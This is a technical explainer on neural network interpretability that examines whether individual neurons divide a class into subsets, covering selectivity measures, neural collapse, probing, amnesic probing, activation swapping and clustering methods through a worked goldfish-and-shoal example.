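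In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of averages and on/off measures, and they also measure how well a neuron separates classes. Their score runs from 0, when a neuron's values have the same distribution for every class, to 1, when the distributions don't overlap at all. In Gemma-2-2B, another language model, neurons scored 0.366 on average for the four news topics. The square of the score is the mutual information as a share of its maximum, so a neuron with exactly this score would carry about 0.27 of the 2 bits needed to identify a topic. An on/off neuron that is on for 99% of inputs can carry at most 0.08 bits.

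### Zeroing a range of values

To test whether the ranges matter to a model's output, Haider and colleagues tried to make the models fail on one class while leaving the others intact. For each neuron and class they computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the activation, and defined the class's range as

[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ].

They then took the top-ranked neurons for the target class (30% of the layer's neurons for Llama, 50% for GPT-2). They compared setting these neurons to zero on every input with setting each one to zero only when its value fell inside the target class's range.

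For GPT-2 on the 14 article categories, zeroing the whole neurons cut accuracy by 81.0 percentage points on the target class and 15.4 on the other classes. Zeroing only the range cut it by 78.2 points on the target class and 1.5 on the others. On the news topics, zeroing only the range reduced the drop on the other classes from 15.5 points to 6.3, with nearly the same effect on the target class.

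Both interventions harm the target class about equally because its range covers nearly all of its own values. The damage to the other classes is more informative. If their values fell in the same range, the two interventions would affect them equally too. Their smaller loss in GPT-2 shows that many of their values lie outside that range, in neurons that a class average would treat as shared.

The separation is far from complete. In Llama, zeroing the range still cut accuracy on the other article categories by 66.3 points, compared with 91.2 for zeroing whole neurons. In BERT, neither method reduced accuracy on the other classes, so zeroing only the range had no advantage there. In GPT-2 on news topics, zeroing the range reduced confidence in the correct answer for the other classes by 22.3 points, compared with 16.3 for whole neurons, although accuracy stayed higher.

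The same paper has some evidence that a neuron's values over a single class usually come close to a single bell curve. If the neuron divided the class into two clearly separate subsets, its values would form two humps. Haider and colleagues counted a neuron as passing their test if its cumulative distribution never differed from a bell curve's by more than 10 percentage points. Between 91% and nearly 100% of Llama's neurons passed, depending on the dataset.

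However, that test is too loose to rule out neurons that divide the class. Two equal humps, each with a standard deviation of 1 and with centres 4 apart, differ from the best-matching bell curve by at most 9.9 points, so they would pass. Yet a cut-off halfway between them would sort about 98% of the inputs correctly. The researchers also report kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and about 1.7 for these two humps. Llama's neurons averaged between 3.2 and 4.0, so two humps of this kind can't be typical. But a few neurons could still divide the class without changing the average much.

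### Constant neurons that a model can't do without

A neuron can also be nearly constant yet essential. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a handful of values in language models that can be 100,000 times larger than the others. In LLaMA2-7B they appear in just two coordinates of the hidden state, and only at the start of the text and at the first full stop or line break. Any ranking by activation at those positions would put these two coordinates first.

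These values stay almost the same whatever the text, so they carry almost no information about differences between texts. Sun and colleagues nevertheless found them indispensable, because they act as bias terms, constants that the rest of the model relies on. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes how the same researchers removed the need for these values by adding components to the model's attention mechanism that supply a constant directly.

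Many models begin every text with the same marker, but the values can be nearly constant without one. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) compares texts from several different tasks in Qwen3-4B, which adds no such marker. The hidden state at the position with the massive activation still has almost the same size and direction across these texts.

Neuron A is a small example of this. It provides more than half of the goldfish logit on every image, and without it the network might predict "carp" instead. If an engineer removed it because it doesn't separate single fish from shoals, the network could stop recognizing goldfish altogether.

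### What remains before averaging

Attribution methods score each neuron on each input, and these scores lose information about differences between inputs only when they are added up. Vu and colleagues chose the comparison neurons for their case studies by total attribution over all images of a class. Their comparison is therefore evidence against using the total, but it doesn't show how well the same attributions would do if one looked at how they vary across images.

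In the three-neuron example, the standard deviation of each neuron's contributions over the 100 images is 0 for neuron A and 2 for neurons B and C. Ranking the neurons by standard deviation instead of by sum reverses their order, with no change to the attribution method. The scores for individual images also show that C contributes in place of B on shoals, which can't be seen from their equal totals.

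A neuron's average contribution over a class is the wrong criterion for finding neurons that divide the class. How much the contribution varies between members is the right thing to measure, but it is only a starting point, since the contribution might vary with the brightness of the picture or for no recognizable reason. A neuron with a high average may still be important, and it may still divide the class.

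## Measuring how strongly a neuron divides a class

The standard deviation of a neuron's values over a class measures how much the neuron varies, but not whether that is a lot for this neuron or whether the variation follows a division within the class, such as one fish or many. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer devised a measure for each of these two questions. Both measures differ from class selectivity, which most studies of single neurons report.

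### Selectivity for a class and for a subset

Class selectivity compares one class with all the others, while subset selectivity compares one part of a class with the rest of that class. A neuron can have either without the other. In the earlier table of four invented neurons, A had only class selectivity and B had only subset selectivity.

Removing selective neurons from a trained network can't show whether the network needed to develop them in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore controlled selectivity during training. They added a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

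loss = cross-entropy − α × (mean selectivity index),

where cross-entropy is the usual penalty for giving the true label a low probability. A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it.

On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, setting α = −1 cut the mean index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. On CIFAR-10, a smaller network lost no accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and lost about 2 points when it fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the lowest strength tested, and at α = 5 accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was only about 25%. Meta AI (2020), summarizing this research, adds that less selective networks handled blur and noise better but were easier to fool with deliberately altered images.

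The networks' selectivity might have moved into combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching each layer for the weighted sum of activations with the highest selectivity. This highest selectivity also fell as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers.

So a network can classify well even if its individual neurons have little class selectivity. But the penalty depends only on class averages, and a network can reduce it to zero with neurons that still divide every class. The experiment doesn't show whether networks need neurons that are selective for subsets of a class.

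Comparing neurons across layers can also be misleading. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, removed increasing numbers of neurons from small networks. When they ranked all neurons in a network together, class selectivity was a poor guide to importance, as Morcos and colleagues had found. When they ranked each layer separately, more selective neurons tended to be more important, at least in networks that replace negative totals with zero. Typical selectivity differs greatly between layers, so a joint ranking mostly compares layers. Anyone looking for neurons that divide a class would also be wise to compare them within a layer.

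### Two measures for a single neuron

Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer's first measure needs labels for the subsets. For a neuron and a subset of a class, it is

s = (μ_subset − μ_rest) / (σ_subset + σ_rest),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's values, and "rest" means the other members of the class. They use the values before the network replaces negative totals with zero (the pre-activations).

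Neuron B in the three-neuron example has a value of 4 on every picture of a single fish and 0 on every shoal, so both standard deviations are zero and s is infinite. If 4 and 0 are instead averages, and the values in each group vary around them with a standard deviation of 1, then s = (4 − 0)/(1 + 1) = 2.

One cut-off always lies s standard deviations from both means, and in this example that cut-off is 2. If the values in each subset follow a bell curve, the cut-off sorts about 98% of the pictures correctly when s is 2, 84% when s is 1 and 69% when s is 0.5.

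A search for the highest scores misses neurons with strongly negative scores. Neuron B scores 2 for single fish and −2 for shoals, so the search would not list it as a neuron for shoals, even though a low value on B identifies shoals just as well as a high value identifies single fish.

A neuron that responds to several subsets also gets a lower score. Suppose a class has five equal subsets and a neuron averages 4 on two of them and 0 on the other three, again with noise of 1. For either of the two, the rest of the class has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, so s = (4 − 1)/(1 + 2) = 1. If the neuron averaged 4 on only one subset and 0 on the rest, it would score 2.

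The second measure needs no subset labels:

v = σ_class / σ_dataset.

The measure divides the neuron's standard deviation over one class (σ_class) by its standard deviation over the whole dataset (σ_dataset). For neuron B, the two subset means lie 2 above and 2 below the class mean, and the noise adds a variance of 1, so σ_class = √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24. σ_dataset depends on how the neuron responds to other classes. The table assumes ten equally large classes, one of which is goldfish, with a noise variance of 1 in every class.

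| Neuron | Average value on the other nine classes | s for single fish | v for goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 on all nine | 2 | 1.69 |
| B | 4 on half of each class, 0 on the other half | 2 | 1.00 |
| B | 10 on two classes, 0 on seven | 2 | 0.54 |
| A (5 on every goldfish picture) | 0 on all nine | 0 | 0.55 |
| Pure noise (0 on every goldfish picture) | 0 on all nine | 0 | 1.00 |

Neuron B separates single fish from shoals equally well in the first three rows, but its v falls by two thirds as its responses to other classes change. In the third row, it scores slightly lower than neuron A, which doesn't separate them at all, and well below a neuron that outputs only noise. A high v is therefore a good reason to examine a neuron, but a neuron with a low v may still divide the class.

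The score v also has an upper limit. The variance over the dataset is at least the average of the variances within its classes. If the classes are equally large, the squares of a neuron's v scores therefore average at most 1, and a neuron with a score above 1 for one class must have a score below 1 for another. With ten such classes, the highest possible score is √10, or about 3.2. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer show a neuron from their experiments with a score of 2.47. The distribution of its values has two humps, and they suggest measuring how clearly a neuron's values split in this way, which would also require no subset labels.

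### Divisions in more than 500 networks

Using these measures, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer found that networks whose neurons divided classes more strongly tended to do better on new pictures. They trained 192 networks on CIFAR-100 with its 20 group labels, 192 on CIFAR-100 with all 100 labels, and 144 on CIFAR-10. The networks differed in eight settings, including depth, width and learning rate. Most reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training pictures, so the differences in test accuracy came from how well they generalized.

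To give each network a single score, the researchers averaged s over the 30 highest-scoring neurons for each subclass, then took the median over all subclasses. For v, they averaged the 30 highest scores for each class and then averaged over the classes.

They ranked the networks by score and by test accuracy, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's coefficient. This is the share of pairs of networks that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a coefficient of 0.71 means that about 85% of pairs are in the same order. They computed it separately for each of the eight settings and averaged the results so that no single setting could dominate. The last column below shows the best result for another family of predictors, which measure how easily small changes to the weights harm the network.

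| Training labels | Coefficient for s | Coefficient for v | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 20 groups | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | – | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | – | 0.84 | 0.68 |

A few neurons are enough for this prediction. The networks had between 1,920 and 2,880 neurons, but using only the best neuron for each subclass still gave a coefficient of 0.69 for s. This suggests that individual neurons, not only patterns over a whole layer, separate the subclasses.

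The evidence that these divisions cause better generalization is weaker. The coefficient for s was 1.0 when only data augmentation (training on shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures) changed, but 0.31 when only the batch size changed. Data augmentation could improve accuracy and strengthen the divisions independently. Varying eight settings makes a coincidence less likely, but none of the experiments changed the divisions directly, whereas Leavitt and Morcos did change class selectivity directly.

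The researchers also looked at single neurons in one of the better networks, which had a test accuracy of 82.31% on the 20 groups. They found the most selective neuron for each of the 100 subclasses. The neuron for rockets had the highest score. During training, its values for rockets moved away from its values for the rest of the group, as if it had been trained to detect rockets, although the network never received a label for them. The neuron for rays, which had the median score, showed the same pattern less clearly. Very few subclasses had a neuron as selective as the one for rockets, so a network may well have no single neuron that cleanly marks a given subset.

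In his doctoral thesis, *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior*, Carbonnelle (2022) proposes a mechanism by which neurons come to divide a class. He trained small networks on artificial data in which each class consisted of several known clusters. Training raised a neuron's average value on the clusters of a class that already activated it most and lowered its average value on those that activated it least. As a result, some neurons came to separate clusters of the same class more strongly than clusters of different classes.

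Both measures tended to increase with depth, so these divisions are not merely carried over from early layers that respond to simple colours and edges. In the layer just before the logits, v fell sharply but s did not, because s compares members of a class only with each other.

### Neural collapse

Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer suspected that v falls because the network gathers each class into a tight cluster before the final classification. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) measured this gathering directly in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained 480 networks of three types on seven image datasets, and kept training long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. In the layer just before the logits, the activations for each class kept moving closer to the class average, and the distances between class averages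 became more nearly equal. Papyan and colleagues named this pattern neural collapse.

A common measure of the collapse within classes is

NC₁ = (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†),

where C is the number of classes, Σ_W the covariance of the activations around their class averages, and Σ_B the covariance of the class averages around the overall average. Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix, and † marks a pseudoinverse, which plays the part of division. The measure therefore expresses the variation within classes relative to the variation between them, and it goes to zero as the classes collapse.

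If the collapse were complete, no neuron in this layer could separate two training pictures of the same class. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023), Yang, Steinhardt and Hu tested whether the little variation that remains still separates subsets of a class. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs with little in common, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 network on the five merged labels. The activations collapsed into five clusters, as expected, but each consisted of two smaller clusters, one for each original class. The smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

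The researchers then tried to recover the ten classes from the activations without using the original labels. They projected the activations onto a plane, split each of the five clusters in two with K-means, and trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten labels. The classifier identified the original class of 93% of the test pictures, about as many as a network trained on all ten original labels.

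This affects the two measures differently. Suppose training shrinks all differences within the goldfish class by a factor of 100, so that neuron B's two averages lie 0.04 apart with noise of 0.01, while the distances between classes stay large. Then s is still 2, but v is close to zero. A neuron in the last layer can therefore divide a class clearly and still have a low v. However, the logits are weighted sums of these activations, so a difference of 0.04 in one neuron will hardly affect them unless the weight is very large.

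The merged classes of CIFAR-10 are also an easy case, because a plane looks nothing like a dog. When Yang and colleagues used the 20 natural groups of CIFAR-100, the divisions were less clear. Buses, pickup trucks and trains were separate from bicycles and motorcycles, but bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together, as were crabs and lobsters. One goldfish and a shoal are probably closer to the CIFAR-100 case. The result depends on the type of network too, since Yang and colleagues found no such clusters in the last layer of VGG networks. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer did find strong variation within classes in VGG networks, but they searched all the layers.

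How far the collapse goes depends on the task. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) points out that Papyan and colleagues measured a ratio of within-class to between-class variation of about 0.0001 for handwritten digits but more than 1 for a reduced set of ImageNet photographs. The last layer of an ImageNet classifier can therefore retain a lot of variation within a class. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) notes that in practice the deepest activations usually vary less within a class than those in intermediate layers but do not collapse completely. Yang and colleagues add that earlier studies disagree about whether the collapse extends to pictures outside the training set. A neuron's v score may therefore differ between training and test pictures.

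### Variation in contributions

Both measures use activations, so they can give a high score to a neuron that has no effect on the class's logit. Measuring how much the neuron's contribution to the logit varies avoids this problem. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) measures this variation for a whole layer at once, using a version of principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most.

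They start from the layer just before the logits and multiply each neuron's activation by its weight into the logit of class k. This gives a list of contributions for every training image with the true label k:

ψ(x) = (w₁a₁(x), w₂a₂(x), …, w_D a_D(x)),

where D is the number of neurons. They then subtract the class average ψ̄ from each list. This centring step removes whatever a neuron contributes equally to every image, so neuron A, which came first in the ranking by totals, drops out.

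Next they compute the covariance of the centred lists and find its principal components v₁, v₂, and so on. Each component is a direction of length 1, and the first accounts for the most variation. The contribution of component l to the logit of image x is

α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) × ((ψ(x) − ψ̄) · v_l).

The second factor measures how far the image lies from the class average along v_l, and the first converts that distance into a change in the logit. The logit is the sum of all α_l(x) plus a term that is the same for every image.

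In the three-neuron example, the contributions are (5, 4, 0) for a single fish and (5, 0, 4) for a shoal. The average is (5, 2, 2), so the centred lists are (0, 2, −2) and (0, −2, 2). All the variation lies along one component, (0, 1, −1)/√2, which separates the two kinds of image perfectly. But its entries add up to 0, so α is 0 for every image. This is correct, because every image has a logit of 9 and there is no variation in the logit to explain.

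If neuron B contributed 6 to single fish instead of 4, the logits would be 11 and 9, and the component's α would be +1 for single fish and −1 for shoals. The values of α therefore identify subsets with a higher or lower logit. Finding subsets that reach the same logit through different neurons requires looking at the second factor on its own.

Neuhaus and colleagues looked for spurious features, which are things that often appear alongside an object and a network mistakes for evidence of it. These raise the logit, so α suits their purpose. They used a ResNet-50 with 2,048 neurons in this layer, trained to resist small deliberate changes to the pixels. For the 128 components with the most variation in each class, they started from a grey picture and altered it to increase α. They kept the ten components whose pictures the network assigned to the class with the most confidence. A person then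 inspected each of these pictures along with the five training images with the highest α. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000 classes in ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, they had 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

One of them is the bird feeder in the class "hummingbird". The second component corresponds to feeders, which are visible in 15% of the training images, and the third to parts of feeders, which appear in another 15%. The network and three others labelled photographs of feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird", including some that showed bees, although "bee" is a separate class.

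For 100 of the features, the researchers collected 75 photographs each that show the feature but not the object. They measured how well a network's probability for the class separated these photographs from real members of the class. The average AUC was 0.630 for the original network, not far above guessing. The test is hard because the researchers only accepted photographs that at least two of four networks, including the original, misclassified. Removing the positive part of α for the spurious components from the logit, without retraining, raised the AUC to 0.763 and lowered accuracy on ordinary test images only from 57.4% to 56.8%. In a more accurate network, ConvNeXt-L, the same correction raised the AUC only from 0.803 to 0.819.

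An earlier method by Singla and Feizi ranks neurons by average instead, and inspects the five with the highest average contribution to each class. For hummingbirds, the images that most activated these five neurons were much alike, and the method did not find the feeder. The first five components for the same network showed more varied groups of images, including the feeders. Of the 100 classes with collected photographs, Singla and Feizi had reported no spurious feature in 46. They reported more features in total, 630 in 357 classes, but used looser criteria. The comparison supports looking at variation instead of averages, but part of the difference may come from using components, which combine many neurons, instead of single neurons.

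### Variation that is noise or goes unused

Among thousands of neurons, some will seem to divide a class purely by chance. Suppose a class has 50 images, as in the ImageNet validation set, and 10 of them belong to a subset. Among 2,000 independent neurons that output only noise, the highest s would typically be about 0.6, the same as for a neuron that sorts 73% of the images correctly. With 500 images in the subset and 2,000 in the rest of the class, as in the groups of CIFAR-100, the highest s would be only about 0.09. If the subset is small, it is therefore safer to choose the neuron using one set of images and compute its s on another.

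A neuron may divide a class in a way that also appears in new images, yet have no effect on the label the network assigns. Neurons that hardly vary may also be essential. Amjad and colleagues ranked all the neurons in a handwritten-digit network together by how much they varied, and found that removing the least variable ones did more damage than removing neurons at random.

In the last layer, the weights show which variation can affect the output. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the standard measure of variation within a class includes directions "invisible to the classifier", and it uses a matrix to weight the directions instead of counting them all equally. This weighting is sensible for measuring how well a network separates its classes, but it can hide divisions within a class. In the three-neuron example, a measure that counted only variation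 in the goldfish logit would be zero, although B and C divide the class perfectly. To confirm that the network relies on each of these neurons, one has to change their activations.

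## When different activation means different treatment

Suppose a neuron is active for pictures of a single goldfish and silent for pictures of a shoal. Later layers might use this difference, and the network might even use different mechanisms to label the two kinds of picture. The second claim is stronger than the first, and each needs its own evidence beyond the difference in activation.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
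|---|---|
| The neuron's activation differs between the subsets | A histogram of its values on each subset, or a linear probe |
| Later layers use the difference | An intervention that gives the neuron the value it has on the other subset |
| The network processes the subsets by different mechanisms | A test of whether an explanation that holds for one subset fails on the other |

Vu and colleagues sorted the goldfish pictures into four clusters and plotted histograms of the values of neuron 322 of Inception-v3 for two of them, one showing mostly single fish and the other shoals. They take the histograms as evidence that the network processes the two kinds of picture differently, but the histograms support only the weakest claim in the table. Even that evidence is partly circular, because the clusters came from the activations of neurons that the same method had selected, so those neurons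 would tend to differ between clusters anyway.

### What a probe can show

A histogram covers only one neuron, so researchers examine a whole layer by training a probe. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the layer's activations, while the network's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that training a probe amounts to estimating the mutual information between the activations and the property.

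A probe can only find a division that someone has labelled. Vu and colleagues compared two small networks that sort handwritten digits into even and odd. One of them had started from the weights of a network trained to name all ten digits. Probes for "even or odd" gave nearly the same results on both networks, but probes for the ten digits showed a clear difference between them.

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same probes to predict it. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, so memorization could account for much of its accuracy on the real tags. A linear probe scored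 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, which is unrelated to a neuron's selectivity for a class.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats a large gap as a sign that the activations encode the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the reasoning behind the control, because the activations might help a probe learn the random tags. The control also suits words better than pictures, because the same words recur in the test data and memorizing them helps the probe. A probe for shoals gains nothing on new pictures by memorizing old ones.

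Even when the activations encode a property, the network may not need it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense was useless for this task because it never varied. A probe still identified the tense of other sentences from one network's activations 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of data with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the ready-made word representations the networks started with. When the researchers trained this type of network from random word representations, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, where guessing would give 50%.

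An image classifier could likewise encode the number of fish in an image without using that number to recognize goldfish. It uses the same layers to recognize all 1,000 classes, and the number of objects may help it recognize some of the others.

### Removing what the probe found

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes to decode information from the final layer of the language model BERT, then deleted that information by removing the directions the probes relied on. They repeated this until a new probe could do little better than always guessing the most common answer, and then measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

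| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest answer | Word prediction, intact | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT's last step depends on parts of speech but apparently not on phrase boundaries, although probes find both. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the boundaries. The result also depends on the task. When BERT predicted hidden words, as in training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5.

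The random control is essential because this way of removing information can also destroy a lot of other information. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test with 45 finer parts of speech. Removing them cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 14.6%, but removing as many random directions cut it to 4.9%, so the drop was no evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per tag, running from the average of all other words to the average of the words with that tag. Accuracy fell to 65.4%, compared with 93.9% for random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses the information. They had no data to repeat the test on phrase boundaries, but removing those did no harm in the earlier test, so excessive removal can't explain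 that result.

A probe's weights are also a poor guide to which parts of a layer matter to the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied the language model Gemma-2-9B as it labelled statements true or false after being told to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into 16,384 features. Only 22 of the 200 features most closely aligned with a truth probe were also among the 200 that most affected the model's answer when changed slightly.

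The researchers then chose features using half the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing 28 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 12.2% of the answers. Removing 28 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 8.5%, and removing 28 random ones changed 1.0%. The features on both lists should have a larger effect, since the researchers selected them partly by their estimated effect on the answer. But removing the probe-only features still changed far more answers than removing random ones.

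### Swapping a neuron's value

To test whether the network uses a neuron's difference between two subsets, take a picture x of a single fish and a picture y of a shoal. Run the network on x, but replace neuron i's activation with its value on y, and let the later layers continue from there. The effect is

Δ = z(x, with aᵢ set to aᵢ(y)) − z(x),

where z is the goldfish logit. Swapping values between two pictures of single fish gives a baseline, since those values vary too.

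This swap is more informative than setting the neuron to zero. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on single fish and 6 on shoals, and its weight into the logit is 1. Setting the neuron to zero lowers the logit by 5 or 6, mostly because the neuron supports the class as a whole. The swap changes the logit by 1, which is the part due to the difference between single fish and shoals. Vu and colleagues did not run such a swap on neuron 322. The interventions in their paper add noise to neurons in two other networks.

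Neuron D in the table of four invented neurons fails this test because its weight into the goldfish logit is zero. D could still influence the label through another class's logit. If it had a weight of −1 into the "carp" logit, swapping its single-fish value of 6 for its shoal value of 0 would raise that logit by 6, and the network might then label the goldfish a carp. The gap between the goldfish logit and the highest other logit is therefore worth recording along with the goldfish logit.

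Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a network into another. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied it to a vision transformer trained to count black shapes. The network keeps a separate list of activations for each patch of the picture, plus one for an extra position that collects information for the final answer. They copied a shape's activations from a picture of two shapes into a picture where the same shape was alone. In the middle layers, this changed the predicted count from 1 to 2, although linear probes recovered the count poorly from such activations. In the final layers, probes recovered the count more than 90% of the time, but copying the activations did not change the predicted count.

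So information that a probe can read may have no effect, while activations that a linear probe reads badly may have a large one. Huang and Chang found the same pattern in one network, using 20 pairs of pictures. They also showed why a swap with no effect is hard to interpret. Probes could read the count from the extra position by the middle layers, but swapping the activations there had an effect only in the final layers, perhaps because later layers were still adding new information at that position.

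The layer therefore matters. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe could tell two tasks apart at every layer of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles text and images, because the tasks use different words. Intervening along a direction that separates the tasks, however, had its largest effect at layer 5.

### Neurons that compensate for each other

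In the three-neuron example, the logit is 9 on every picture, so it can't be used to tell single fish from shoals. Different interventions on a single-fish picture lead to different conclusions about whether the network uses that distinction.

| Intervention | A | B | C | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Give B its shoal value | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Give C its shoal value | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
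| Give both B and C their shoal values | 5 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Remove the direction between the subset averages | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

Swapping either neuron alone changes the logit by 4. Swapping both has no effect, and neither does mean projection. These results are consistent because the logit depends on the sum of B and C, which is 4 for every picture. It doesn't depend on their difference, which distinguishes the two kinds of picture. The single swaps show that both neurons affect the logit, but they do so by creating combinations of activations that no goldfish picture in the example produces.

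The backup network from the table of attribution scores has the opposite problem, because removing either neuron has no effect unless the other is removed too. Researchers should therefore intervene on neurons both separately and together.

Whether the three-neuron network has one mechanism or two depends on what counts as an explanation. Setting C to zero leaves the logit at 9 for a single fish but lowers it to 5 for a shoal, so the explanation "the logit comes from A and B" holds for the first subset but not the second. The explanation "the logit is the sum of A, B and C" holds for both. A fair test has to define what counts as an explanation beforehand, for example by looking for the smallest set of neurons that keeps the logit within 1 of its original value. Researchers who study language models run a similar test when they find a circuit on one subset of a task and try it on another.

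By this standard, a network can use a difference in activation without having two mechanisms. For the neuron that activates at 5 on single fish and 6 on shoals, the difference changes the logit by 1, but the same weight explains the neuron's contribution in both cases.

### One activation with several causes

Two subsets can also give a neuron the same activation for different reasons. Suppose neuron A adds the values of two neurons in the layer below, one that responds to a large eye and one that responds to many small orange patches. Single fish give these neurons the values 5 and 0, and shoals give them 0 and 5, so A's value is 5 for both subsets. A histogram of A's values would show no division, and swapping A's value between a single fish and a shoal would have no effect.

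Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, devised a method that looks below the neuron for its causes. For each of the 100 images that activate neuron k most, they score every neuron i in the next lower layer by gradient times activation:

Rᵢ = Aᵢ · ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ,

where A is an activation. This works like the attribution scores for a class, except that it explains a neuron instead of a logit. In the example, R is (5, 0) for a single fish and (0, 5) for a shoal. K-means then groups the lists of scores, and each group becomes a "virtual neuron". For a new image, the program computes R and assigns it to the virtual neuron with the nearest centre.

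Dreyer and colleagues applied the method to the layer before the logits in three ResNet networks trained on ImageNet. The method separated printed letters from orcas, both of which activated the same neuron. For a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50, splitting the images into two groups made each group look much more uniform, while most neurons seemed to have a single meaning. The researchers measured uniformity with CLIP, a separate network that gives similar pictures similar lists of numbers. In all three networks, with two to five groups per neuron, grouping by R produced more uniform groups than grouping by the layer's activations. This is probably because the activations reflect everything in the picture, including the background, while R covers only what drives the neuron.

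However, how similar two images look doesn't show whether they activate a neuron for the same reason. One neuron seemed to respond to triangular shapes, including the blades of toy windmills and the ears of dogs, but CLIP separated the dogs from the windmills. Intervening on the lower neurons would show whether different ones drive each group, but the paper reports no such interventions. The 100 images also came from all of ImageNet, so the groups often fall in different classes. To find divisions within the goldfish class, one would have to apply the method to goldfish pictures alone.

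### Mechanism as a hidden variable

Vu and colleagues model the mechanism with a hidden variable, called M here. For goldfish, M might be 0 or 1. Nobody observes M directly, so the researchers set two requirements for inferring it.

M must be inferable from Z_S, the list of the chosen neurons' activations, so the remaining uncertainty H(M | Z_S) should be close to zero. This requirement is called explainability power. The network must also use the division to make predictions for this class, a requirement called non-redundancy. Finding clusters is not enough, because clustering the raw pixels of handwritten digits can sort them by digit before the network has computed anything. A network may also learn a pattern that it uses only for other classes.

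If M is the difference between single fish and shoals, neuron D meets the requirement of explainability power but not that of non-redundancy. In the three-neuron example, A affects the logit but carries no information about M. B carries information about M and affects the logit, but whether the division itself meets the non-redundancy requirement depends on which intervention one accepts as proof that the network uses it.

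A researcher who finds the mechanisms by clustering Z_S can satisfy explainability power by accident, because Z_S then determines the clusters by construction and H(M | Z_S) is zero however arbitrary the clusters are. Testing for explainability power requires independent knowledge of M, which is why Vu and colleagues also experimented on networks trained to contain known divisions.

For non-redundancy, they select neurons by how much information they carry about the class logit, rather than about all the later layers, which also serve other classes. This should exclude many irrelevant patterns, but it would find nothing in the three-neuron example because the logit is constant there.

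### Discrete or graded mechanisms

The idea that M has a few separate values is an assumption. The user chooses how many clusters to look for, and Vu and colleagues used four for both goldfish and bees.

Mechanisms are certainly discrete in one sense, because in a network that replaces negative totals with zero, two inputs that activate the same neurons pass through the same weights. But with thousands of neurons, almost every picture is likely to have its own pattern of active neurons. To count only two or four mechanisms, a researcher has to group similar patterns and decide how similar they must be.

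One mechanism may instead change gradually into another. Suppose B is 4(1 − t) and C is 4t, where t rises from 0 for one fish to 1 for a large shoal. The logit is still 9 for every picture. K-means with two clusters would split the pictures somewhere along this range, even though pictures just either side of the split have almost identical activations. Dreyer and colleagues examined neurons ranging from ones whose images formed clearly separate groups to ones whose images had no visible division, so real networks may well contain both cases.

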